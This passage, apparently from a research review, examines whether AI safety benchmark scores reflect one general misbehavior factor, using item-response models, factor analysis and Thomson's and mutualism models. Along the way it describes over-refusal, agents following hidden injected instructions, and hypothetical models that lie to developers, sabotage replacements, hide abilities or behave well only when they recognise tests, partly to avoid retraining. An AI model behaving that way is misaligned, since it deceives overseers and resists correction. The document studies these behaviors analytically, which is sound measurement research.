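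Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 newer models on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the rankings, was .10. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages .25 for four unrelated ones. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and on ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets, but it was the safest on AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions.

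This is weaker evidence against a general factor than it appears. On InjecAgent, one of the four benchmarks, 10 of the 11 models with complete data never fell for an attack, so the results give almost no information about how the models rank. On AgentDojo, surprisingly, three of the most capable models in the group (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) fell for every attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including hidden ones.

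An error in the direction of the scores would produce the same pattern and is worth ruling out. AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench have a rank correlation of −.53. If the AgentDojo scores were reversed, the correlation would be +.53, and Grok would be the least safe model on AgentDojo, ODCV-Bench and AgentHarm.

Benchmark results can also differ because incompetence affects their scores differently. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was one of the weakest models but scored as the safest on AgentHarm. It also had the lowest score for recognizing harmless records on R-Judge. Because lack of skill can raise the score on one test and lower it on another, two tests can have a low correlation even if both partly measure the same tendency.

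Question format also has a large effect. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same test items as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The open-ended versions raised measured safety by about 5 percentage points on the bias test and about 20 on the sycophancy test. He also estimated how reliably a combined score from four safety benchmarks would distinguish six leading models. The estimate was .25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to .88, so the result is compatible with anything from no general factor to a strong one.

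All of these comparisons use few benchmarks, and each benchmark has its own format and scoring rules. Petrova and Burden used one format and one judge throughout, which removes that source of disagreement but may itself make the scores correlate. Researchers could test the judge's effect by having different judges score different behaviors for the same 24 models. If behaviors scored by different judges correlated less than behaviors scored by the same judge, part of the general factor would be a product of the judging.

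## Item-response studies of safety benchmarks: evidence for several factors

Petrova and Burden scored 37 behaviors with one judge and found one dominant component. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored eight existing safety benchmarks, each as its creators prescribe, and found that no single factor fits the results. They settled on three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

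### Eight benchmarks and two stages of analysis

The table groups the benchmarks by the factor they load on most.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Scorer | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
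| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

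The team collected one response to each item from up to 192 language models. They first fitted a separate two-parameter item-response model to each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the resulting eight trait estimates, using the 134 language models with a valid score on every item.

| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA .32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI .88 |
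| Three | 77% | CFI .97 |

One factor is clearly too few, since its RMSEA exceeds the usual limit of .06. RMSEA improves with each added factor but never meets that limit. The choice between two and three factors is much closer. CFI passes its threshold of .95 only with three. Parallel analysis also keeps three factors when it uses the same extraction method as the factor analysis, but it keeps two when it is based on principal components.

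The two-stage method assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait. To check this, the team fitted models with one to four traits directly to the individual items. BIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, was best with two traits. Adding a second trait raised the log-likelihood of answers from held-out language models by 14,718, adding a third raised it by 6,794, and adding a fourth raised it by 2,286. The curve flattens after three traits, but there is no sharp cutoff.

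Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore treat "at least two" factors as the robust conclusion, which seems right. A three-factor model of eight scores leaves only 7 degrees of freedom. The truthfulness and contextual harm factors also rest on two benchmarks each, so each mostly restates one correlation: .52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and .58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

### Refusal strictness and its opposite pole

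Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at .89, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −.67 and −.77. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard by answering harmless requests, so the negative correlations mean that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

A model's general tendency to refuse, or strictness, resembles response bias on a questionnaire. One can treat its refusal of harmful requests as strictness plus discernment, the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and its refusal of harmless requests as strictness minus discernment. The two kinds of refusal correlate at .67 to .77, so by the formula for response bias, (1 + r)/2, strictness accounts for roughly 83 to 89% of the variation between models. Discernment accounts for at most the remaining 11 to 17%, which also includes noise.

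Averaging these benchmarks cancels most of what they have in common. A strict model gains on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and then loses on OR-Bench-Hard. With correlations of .89, −.77 and −.67, the variance of the average of three standardized scores is:

(3 + 2 × (.89 − .77 − .67)) / 9 = .21

If the evaluator reverses OR-Bench-Hard before averaging, all three correlations are positive and the variance is .85. The standard deviation between models is therefore about twice as large as without the reversal. The reversed average is also easier to estimate from a short test. With 25 items chosen to suit each model, the estimate's rank correlation with the full average was .96, compared with .79 without the reversal.

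However, the reversed average measures strictness, not safety. A model that refused every request would get the highest possible score. The unreversed average does penalize such a model, but it gives similar scores to a strict model and a permissive one. To learn whether a model refuses the right requests, a developer has to look at the two kinds of test separately.

The trade-off may also depend on which models and tests researchers choose. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models. The correlation would be strongly negative if the models differed mainly in strictness. The 95% confidence interval is about −.46 to .41, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies.

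Some of those models differ in discernment. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and produced unsafe content for 0.16% of harmful ones, while the rates for Airavata 7B were 40.7% and 11.7%. The measures also differ, because Al Hasan and Biswas count a safe answer to a harmful prompt as a success, so a model can score well without refusing. Several models also produced almost no unsafe content, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

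### Factors that match the scoring methods

The names of the other two factors fit their benchmarks poorly. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it is one of the two benchmarks in the truthfulness factor. AdvBench tests the same thing but is in the contextual-harm factor. The other benchmark in that factor, Health-ORSC, covers over-refusal and "safety completion", according to its full title. The paper calls the names summaries of loading patterns, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say in a blog post that they "eyeballed" those patterns.

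The scoring methods match the factors better than the names do. Language models score all four refusal-strictness benchmarks, string matching scores both contextual-harm benchmarks, and other automatic scorers handle the two truthfulness benchmarks. Eight benchmarks can be divided into groups of four, two and two in 210 ways, so a perfect match would be unlikely by chance, though the last group is loosely defined. The factors may therefore partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. This is an inference from the study's list of scorers, not one of its findings.

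String matching could easily produce such a factor. It typically looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot", so a model that declines in its own words counts as complying, and one that apologizes before helping counts as refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that keyword matching can't reliably identify partial refusals. AdvBench and Health-ORSC might correlate because some models use the stock phrases more than others. The correlation of .65 between contextual harm and refusal strictness also makes sense if both factors reflect refusals and appear separate because of the scorers.

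But scoring is probably only part of the explanation. If AdvBench and Health-ORSC were only cruder measures of strictness, they should show the same trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard, and they don't. Scoring is also a weak explanation for the truthfulness pair, because a classifier and a similarity score have little in common.

A judge biased toward some models' writing style would raise their scores on all four refusal-strictness benchmarks, so that bias couldn't explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores move in the opposite direction from the other three. A judge that labeled responses as refusals too readily could explain it, but real differences in how often models refuse are a simpler explanation. Rescoring the saved AdvBench responses with an LLM judge would test whether string matching produced the contextual-harm factor. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal-strictness factor, string matching would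 seem to be the cause.

A study of HarmBench alone removes most of this uncertainty, because the same two LLM judges score every response. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, to test whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could account for the results. They excluded three other refusal datasets on the leaderboard because nearly every model passed nearly every item.

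The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared their predictions of the hidden responses by log-loss, where lower is better. The last column converts the log-loss to the typical probability each model gave to the actual response.

| Model of the responses | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter | .470 | .63 |
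| One trait, with a minimum pass rate for each item | .322 | .72 |
| Two traits, no assigned groups | .287 | .75 |
| Three traits: direct requests, requests with context, copyright | .258 | .77 |

Even with constant scoring, refusal doesn't behave as a single trait. But about 70% of the improvement in fit from the first row to the last comes from giving each item a minimum pass rate that even the least strict models reach, which requires no second trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that HarmBench was the only one of their eight benchmarks where such a minimum improved the fit, and they suggest lenient judging as the reason. Some of what looks like a second trait in the simplest model may therefore come from the judges.

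Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal level and found that they still differed on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when the models were matched separately on each kind of request. Models from different developers may therefore differ in which kinds of request they refuse, as well as in how strict they are overall.

These findings give some reason to question the first stage of the larger study, which gives each language model a single HarmBench score. An item-response model with 81 respondents and 398 items is also hard to estimate. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often look quite different from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods.

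### Safety tests that measure reasoning

Some benchmarks described as safety benchmarks mostly measure something else. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits a multi-trait item-response model to 100 open models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The analysis found two main dimensions, one for general reasoning and one for safety, without using labels for which benchmarks were which. The table shows how scores on five of the safety benchmarks correlate with each dimension, with the safety dimension reversed so that higher values mean safer.

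| Benchmark | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | .32 | .90 |
| WildJailbreak | .14 | .90 |
| XSTest | .46 | .53 |
| BBQ | .85 | .06 |
| WMDP | −.89 | −.21 |

BBQ tests for social stereotypes, but it also requires a model to keep track of who did what. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and a model that confuses the two may give the stereotyped answer by mistake. WMDP asks about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a lack of knowledge counts as safe. A weak model therefore does badly on BBQ and well on WMDP. BBQ correlates with reasoning ability at .85 and WMDP at −.89, so from reasoning ability alone we would expect the two benchmarks to correlate at about .85 × −.89, or −.76. In a factor analysis of safety scores that included both, this could easily look like a conflict between two kinds of safety.

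Over-refusal tests also measure a mix of safety and reasoning. Half of XSTest consists of harmless requests that look dangerous, and its scores load fairly evenly on the two dimensions. WildJailbreak's 250 harmless items load more on reasoning, while its 2,000 harmful ones load more on safety. Recognizing that an alarming request is harmless may take some intelligence, so over-refusal could reflect both strictness and poor understanding.

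The two dimensions depend on which benchmarks Ai2 included. With six reasoning benchmarks in the set, a reasoning dimension was almost certain to appear. The safety dimension mostly measures resistance to jailbreaks and harmful requests, so it is closer to a refusal factor than to alignment in general. The models also all date from March 2025 or earlier.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, show how a one-trait model can hide a mixture of traits. They fitted a separate one-trait model to each of six benchmarks, mainly to make testing cheaper. The resulting "safety ability" ranked language models almost exactly as raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least .97. This is weak evidence for a single trait, because a benchmark that mixed two traits could give the same result. On the biology part of WMDP, a language model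 gains safety ability by answering questions wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues accept that safety may not be one trait, since a language model can resist direct harmful requests and still fall for hidden instructions. They also consider it ill-posed to validate one safety benchmark against another, because the benchmarks target different harms.

### Propensities with an ideal range

The two-parameter model was made for abilities, where more is always better. A model that is better at arithmetic should be more likely to solve any arithmetic problem. Strictness doesn't work this way, because a model can have too much of it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a different equation for such tendencies, which they call propensities:

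P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the model is likely to succeed. The first σ is small when θ is too low, and the second is small when θ is too high. The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the range, and the slope a is steeper when the range is narrower.

In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble, and an overly cautious one takes the $10. If θ is risk aversion, the ideal range is −3 to 1, and the basic slope is 1, a model at θ = −1 always chooses correctly. A model at either limit of the range has about a .54 probability of choosing correctly, and a model at θ = 3 has a probability of only .04.

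When the upper limit is infinite, the second σ becomes 1 and the equation reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model. A clearly harmful request has only a lower limit on strictness, since refusing it is always right, and a clearly harmless one has only an upper limit. An ordinary item-response model can handle both kinds of request by giving the harmless items a negative discrimination. The two-sided equation is more useful for a single request with two ways to fail, such as a medical question where a full answer is dangerous but a refusal leaves a patient without help.

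Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also estimated the limits differently, by having GPT-4.1 read each item and assign its range from a written guide. A model's score therefore doesn't depend on which other models took the test. They measured risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. When system prompts pushed 12 models toward one extreme or the other, the measured propensity usually shifted in the same direction, with correlations of .9 or more in most cases.

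That shows the measure can detect a change the researchers prompt for, but it shows little about how models behave without such a prompt. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions only slightly. It raised AUROC, an accuracy measure on which guessing scores .5, by .019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen and by .0015 on those it had. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to a general set of propensities. Neither study tests whether different kinds of misbehavior share a factor.

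### Why one study found one factor and another found several

The one-factor and three-factor results differ less than their factor counts suggest. The leading dimension explains 60% of the variance in Petrova and Burden's data and 47% in the eight benchmarks. The studies also cover different behavior. Deception, manipulation and sabotage make up much of the list of 37, whereas six of the eight benchmarks are about when to refuse. A general tendency to deceive and sabotage could exist even if refusals split into several factors.

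Over-refusal is the most obvious omission from the 37 behaviors. Without it, being very strict barely lowers a model's scores, and the data can't show the trade-off. But over-refusal can't explain the whole difference. Even without OR-Bench-Hard, truthfulness would be nearly unrelated to refusal strictness (.01), and scores on AHB and TruthfulQA correlate −.56. Honesty in Petrova and Burden's scenarios usually means telling a user something unwelcome, while TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so the two studies may be measuring different things under similar names.

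Petrova and Burden's use of a single judge can make unrelated behaviors correlate, while the other study's mix of scorers can make related behaviors look separate. The true structure could therefore lie anywhere between the two studies' results.

The samples also differ, with Petrova and Burden testing 24 widely used models and the other study testing 134, including some with as few as a billion parameters. The larger sample also makes small factors much easier to detect. Petrova and Burden's second component has an eigenvalue of about 2.9, which is too small to pass parallel analysis with 24 models. With 134 models, random eigenvalues would rarely exceed about 2.4, so a second component of 2.9 would pass. Some of that 2.9 is surely noise from the small sample, but the single-factor finding may be due as much to the number of models as to how they behave.

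## What a general misbehavior factor would and would not show about causes

Even if larger studies with several judges confirmed that one factor accounts for most kinds of misbehavior, they wouldn't show that the factor is a cause. Behavior scores can show whether one factor fits the correlations between misbehaviors, but not whether the misbehaviors share one cause. Many people would still conclude that something inside the models makes them misbehave, and that a developer who removed it would fix lying, sabotage, flattery and cheating together.

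In the four-behavior example, with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5, the three products of correlations all equal .168, as they would if a single cause worked the way Spearman's equation describes. Unequal products would have ruled out a single cause of this kind, but equal products don't prove there is one, because other arrangements could have produced the same correlations.

Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that a trait exists. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden cite a demonstration in which people toss coins and the researcher treats each toss as an answer to a test item. The results fit a standard item-response model perfectly, although no trait determines how the coins land.

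A principal component is a worse candidate for a cause than a factor is. Borsboom (2006) explains that a component is calculated from the scores, just as a test total is calculated from its items, so it can't cause them. The 60.2% that Petrova and Burden report is for a component. To turn it into a causal claim, someone has to propose an unobserved variable that causes the 37 scores.

### Many small causes

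The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson was an early critic of inferring a cause from a factor. According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), he realized as early as 1914 that the data on mental tests did not require Spearman's general factor. Thomson assumed that the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. He did not specify what a bond is, and it could be an inherited gene, a piece of information or a habit of thought. In a language model, the elements might include a habit of agreeing with confident users, a tendency to state guesses as facts, and the effects of one batch of training examples that rewarded shortcuts.

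Suppose there are 1,000 such elements, which vary independently between models, each with a variance of 1. A model's lying score is the sum of 640 elements picked at random. Its sabotage score is the sum of 490, its flattery score the sum of 360 and its cheating score the sum of 250. The variance of a sum of independent elements is the number of elements, so it is 640 for lying and 490 for sabotage. On average, 64% of the 490 sabotage elements, or about 314, also belong to lying. Only these shared elements contribute to the covariance, which is therefore about 314, and the correlation is:

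314 / √(640 × 490) = .56

More generally, if two behaviors draw on shares p and q of N elements, the expected correlation is:

r = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

The shares .64, .49, .36 and .25 are the squares of the four loadings, so the formula gives the same six correlations as Spearman's. The products are again all .168, and a factor analysis would yield one general factor. But no single element accounts for more than .4% of the variance in any score. In a random draw, the correlations would match only approximately. With 1,000 elements, the correlation between lying and sabotage would usually fall between .53 and .59.

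*Measuring mental capacity* compares the two models and says that they are statistically indistinguishable but imply radically different accounts of how the brain works. They also imply different results when a developer fixes a misbehavior. The table shows how many standard deviations the other behaviors would fall after each of three kinds of fix that lower cheating by one standard deviation.

| What the fix changes | Lying | Sabotage | Flattery |
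|---|---|---|---|
| A single cause of all four behaviors | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| All 250 elements behind cheating, equally | .40 | .35 | .30 |
| Only the part specific to cheating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row follows from Spearman's equation. Cheating has a loading of .5, so the cause has to fall by two standard deviations to lower cheating by one, and that lowers lying by 2 × .8 = 1.6 standard deviations. In the second row, which follows Thomson's model, the fix affects other behaviors only through the elements they share with cheating. Both models predict some improvement in other behaviors, so some improvement is not enough to show a single cause.

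Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson never got rid of the general factor. Any bond can contribute to any test, so Tredoux regards the whole set of bonds as general intelligence divided into parts. He also rejects Thomson's claim that the laws of chance alone produce the pattern, because the share of bonds each test draws on plays the same role as a loading. He is right about the shares, since we chose 64, 49, 36 and 25% to match the squared loadings, and other shares would have produced a different table. Whether to call the 1,000 elements together "general misbehavior" is largely a question of terminology, but a developer who wants to remove the misbehavior would still have to change hundreds of them, rather than the one thing that would need changing if it had a single cause.

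*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) lists three objections from earlier researchers to Thomson's model as an account of human intelligence. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forward correlates only modestly with repeating them backward. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest. Researchers could look for the same signs in language models, for instance by checking whether a test of one simple kind of lie loads as highly as a long and varied sabotage task.

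*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a note on a statistics website, suggests another way to distinguish a one-factor model from Thomson's. Under a one-factor model, language models' average scores over many repetitions should lie along a straight line, however many behaviors researchers measure. Thomson's model does not require this. The test works only if the part of each score specific to one behavior is pure noise, which averages out. If that part also has a stable component, as Revelle found for questionnaire items, the averages will not all lie on the line, even when the one-factor model is correct.

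### Misbehaviors that strengthen one another

Behaviors can also correlate because each one encourages the others. Van der Maas and colleagues introduce this idea with the example of lakes. If the lakes with the cleanest water also have the most fish and the most varied plants, a factor analysis will yield a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists can explain this pattern by interactions among the parts of each lake, so they don't need to look for a single underlying quality.

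In their model of intelligence, called mutualism, abilities start out uncorrelated and help each other grow. A better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The level of ability i, written xᵢ, changes over time according to:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level the ability would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability i gets from ability j. Growth stops when:

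xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each final level therefore includes a portion of all the others. If four behaviors have K values that are uncorrelated and equally variable between models, and every M is .14, their final levels correlate .42 with one another, the average correlation in the four-misbehavior table. With suitable unequal values of M, the equations can reproduce the whole table, even though nothing in them corresponds to a general factor.

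Cheating and lying could reinforce each other during training if training rewards both, although this is speculation. A model that cheats on programming tasks gets practice at lying when it reports its results, and a model that lies well gets away with more cheating. In that case, stopping the lying early in training would also limit the cheating, but stopping it after training might not, because the model has already learned to cheat and its weights no longer change.

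Researchers could test mutualism with saved copies of many models from different stages of training. It predicts that misbehaviors will be nearly uncorrelated at first and correlate more as training goes on. A single cause that developed gradually could produce the same trend, so the test would be more convincing if suppressing one behavior midway also slowed the growth of the others.

van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that under mutualism the general factor is only an index with no causal role, and that looking for it in genes or the brain is pointless. Research on mental illness has a similar dispute. Caspi and colleagues proposed a general factor of psychopathology in 2014, because people with one disorder are more likely to have others. But disorders can also feed one another, as when insomnia worsens depression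 and depression worsens insomnia.

### Factor levels that the scores do not determine

Even if one factor is the right description, the scores don't fully determine each model's level on it. Four tests give each model four scores, but Spearman's equation has five unknowns per model: its level on the factor and a specific part for each test. More than one set of levels can therefore fit the same data perfectly.

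We can calculate how different those sets can be. For each behavior, divide the squared loading by one minus the squared loading, then add the results:

.64/.36 + .49/.51 + .36/.64 + .25/.75 = 3.63

The best estimate of the factor from the four scores accounts for 3.63/(1 + 3.63), or .784, of the factor's variance, a share called the factor's determinacy. The remaining .216 can come from any variable unrelated to all four scores. Adding such a variable to the estimate gives one valid set of factor levels, and subtracting it gives another. Both sets have exactly the right loadings, but they correlate at only .784 − .216, or about .57. The psychometrician Louis Guttman published this measure of disagreement in 1955.

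Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, explains that infinitely many mathematically exchangeable sets of levels fit any common factor model, and that few textbooks mention the problem. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, stresses that small samples do not cause this indeterminacy. Testing a thousand more language models on the same four behaviors would therefore leave the .57 unchanged.

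Testing more behaviors reduces this indeterminacy. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) shows that it disappears as the number of measures grows toward infinity. With 37 behaviors and an average squared loading of about .60, similar to Petrova and Burden's, any two valid sets of factor levels would correlate at least about .96. Steiger considers it circular to appeal to an unlimited supply of further measures, because doing so assumes that the new measures will share the old factor. For example, a developer who adds twenty tests of dishonesty may get a precise score for dishonesty rather than for misbehavior in general.

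With four behaviors, a single model's factor level is very uncertain. If the scores are normally distributed, a model with an estimated level of 1 could easily have a level anywhere from .1 to 1.9. Peeters describes a long dispute over whether this is ordinary uncertainty about one true value or whether many possible sets of factor scores are equally legitimate. On either view, a safety team shouldn't read much into a small difference between two models' factor scores.

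The same problem arises when researchers look inside the models for the factor. Two internal measurements that correlate only .57 could both have exactly the loadings the analysis requires, so matching the loadings does not show that a measurement has captured the cause of the misbehavior.

### Common causes that are not traits

Steiger illustrates a common cause with house fires. Fires that draw more fire trucks also do more damage, because large fires cause both. The size of the fire fully explains the correlation, but it is not a property of the trucks. A general misbehavior factor could likewise have one real common cause that is not a disposition of the models.

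The most obvious candidate is the amount of safety training. Suppose half of the models in a sample had careful safety training and half did not. On average, the half without it scores 1.6 standard deviations higher on lying, 1.4 on sabotage, 1.2 on flattery and 1.0 on cheating. Within each half, the four behaviors are uncorrelated. The correlations across the whole sample are then exactly those in the four-behavior table, so factor analysis would find one general factor even though there are only two kinds of model.

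Borsboom and colleagues describe this result in general form. A statistical model with n factors predicts the same correlations as one with n + 1 types, so the correlations alone can't distinguish five personality factors from six types of people. With language models, researchers can at least look for the types by checking whether the correlations vanish among models from the same developer.

Safety training would still be a common cause in the historical sense, because a company that had spent more on it would have released a model that misbehaved less in every way. But if the company trained against each behavior separately, more training against lying might not reduce sabotage.

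Three other influences could raise or lower every score in a battery, apart from the overlap with capability that Petrova and Burden's data show.

| Influence | Why all the behaviors would load | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestry | Models built from the same base model inherit many of its habits | Compare models within each family |
| A single judge | The judge's preferences affect every score | Have different judges score different behaviors |
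| Awareness of being tested | Models that recognize tests more often behave better on all of them | Make the scenarios more or less obviously artificial |

Awareness of being tested is an especially troublesome cause because it can make test scores differ from ordinary behavior. Suppose two models misbehave equally often in ordinary use, but one recognizes most tests and behaves well during them. That model will score much better on the general factor. The factor would then mainly measure how well models recognize tests, which in this case is unrelated to how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

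A judge's preferences may reflect patterns in language. Psychologists have long debated a general factor of human personality, on which socially desirable traits such as kindness, calm and diligence all load. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to look for this factor in the way books and internet posts use trait words. The factor it found ran from undesirable to desirable traits and correlated .86 with the general factor in older human data. Part of the human factor may therefore come from how people talk about one another, although the texts also describe real people, whose good traits may go together. An LLM judge trained on the same kind of text could give a pleasant response high scores for honesty, care and restraint, regardless of what the model had done.

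### Differences between models and processes inside one

The correlations describe how models differ from each other, but safety questions are often about one model. After an agent sabotages a task, its developer wants to know what made that agent do it. Saying that the agent has a high level of general misbehavior mostly restates how it compares with other models rather than explaining the sabotage.

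Borsboom (2015) explains in *What is causal about individual differences?* that a person's factor level expresses only their position in a population. A level of 1 on a standard normal factor means that about 84% of the population is lower. If developers replaced the worst-behaved language models with safer ones, a remaining older model's level on a misbehavior factor would rise without any change in its weights.

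Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden imagine Einstein being asked to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps, but it helps describe why Einstein would solve more such problems than most people.

Two coding agents may falsely report that their programs passed every test, one because it misread the output and the other because training rewarded confident reports. The agents could have the same factor level even though their developers would need different fixes. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which each simulated person had a different structure, with one factor for some and two or more for others. When the researchers analyzed the whole population at one point in time, a model with one or two factors fit very well, although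 it was wrong for most of the individuals.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a factor can't be a cause in a population unless changing it would affect at least some of the individuals. Borsboom replied that you can lower someone's relative position by changing either that person or everyone else. But he is unsatisfied by a causal account that leaves out individuals, and he grants that Weinberger's conclusion is plausible. For AI safety, Weinberger's standard is the useful one because a developer wants to know what would happen if they changed this particular model.

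The absence of a general factor doesn't rule out a common cause, because a cause that is equally strong in every model produces no factor. Suppose one feature of training raises the rates of lying, sabotage, flattery and cheating by 30 percentage points in every model. Standardizing the scores subtracts each behavior's average across models, which removes the 30 points. A factor analysis could then find the four behaviors unrelated, even though removing that feature of training would reduce all of them.

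A cause that exists in only one model can make misbehaviors correlate across the whole sample. If misbehaviors are otherwise uncorrelated across 24 models, but one model is three standard deviations worse on all of them, the expected correlation between any two rises to about .26. A researcher might then attribute a general tendency to all 24 models when only one has it. Repeating the analysis with a different model left out each time would reveal this.

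### The case for factors

A factor can still be useful for prediction despite these objections. In the four-behavior example, the scores for sabotage, flattery and cheating together predict the lying score with a correlation of about .64. The prediction depends only on the correlations among the behaviors, so it works equally well whether they come from one cause, a thousand elements or mutual reinforcement. It will also hold for new models as long as they resemble those in the sample. Factors also compress data. With one factor, 37 loadings can approximate the 666 correlations among 37 behaviors.

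A factor can also justify looking for a cause. If lying and sabotage are strongly correlated across a varied set of models, it is more reasonable to look for a single source of the differences in both. The loadings suggest where to start. The behaviors with the highest loadings should change most if someone finds the cause and alters it.

Some psychometricians hold that factor analysis makes sense only if latent traits are real. Borsboom and colleagues argue that anyone who estimates a person's level on a trait admits that the estimate could be wrong, and it can't be wrong unless there is a true level. They contrast this with socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighborhood. A raise increases someone's status, not the other way around. A safety rating that averages several benchmarks is like socioeconomic status, and it can be useful even if it doesn't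 correspond to anything real inside a model. A developer who says that a misbehavior trait caused the low rating makes a much stronger claim. Borsboom and colleagues would treat a factor model's good fit to the data as some evidence for that claim, but not as proof.

In *Personometrics*, a 2025 post on the Replication Index blog, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that personality traits are real causes. He reasons that answers to a shyness questionnaire don't cause shy behavior, so if the answers predict the behavior, a common cause must produce both. As further evidence, he cites people's consistency across situations, and twin studies that suggest some internal causes of behavior are heritable. He also accuses skeptics like Revelle of studying measuring instruments without a theory of what they measure.

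Revelle criticizes psychologists for treating general factors of ability, personality and psychopathology as real without examining the alternatives. He thinks tests should be judged mainly by their usefulness, since practical knowledge is sometimes worth more than years of studying theory.

Schimmack argues persuasively that the answers themselves don't produce the behavior. But his argument doesn't rule out Thomson's many small causes, which would also make answers and behavior correlate. His best evidence comes from outside the correlations between test items, and a misbehavior factor in language models would need outside evidence too. Revelle's standard is enough for a company that only wants a shorter test, but a company that wants to remove the source of the misbehavior needs to know whether there is a single source, which is closer to Schimmack's concern.

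### What a factor says about goals

The most worrying explanation for a general misbehavior factor is that some models pursue goals of their own. A model has a goal in this sense if it tends to choose whatever actions would bring about a particular outcome and changes its actions when circumstances change. A model with the goal of avoiding retraining, for example, might lie to its developers, sabotage a replacement and hide its abilities. If models differed in how strongly they had this goal, those behaviors would correlate across models.

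A hidden goal would probably produce a positive factor, but so would weak safety training, a villain-like persona that some models learned, or a general tendency to go along with whatever the context suggests. Suppose someone thinks weak safety training is four times as likely as a hidden goal to be the main explanation. If each would produce a positive factor with probability .9, finding a positive factor leaves the odds at four to one. To change the odds, researchers need a result that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

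| Explanation | Which behaviors should load | Effect of incentives and observation | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | Those that serve the goal, such as deceiving overseers and resisting shutdown | More misbehavior when it would help reach the goal, less when the model expects to be caught | Removing the benefit stops the misbehavior, but training against one method may lead to another |
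| Weak safety training | Those that some developers train against more than others do | Little effect, except where training covered only test-like situations | Training against one behavior mainly changes that behavior and similar ones |
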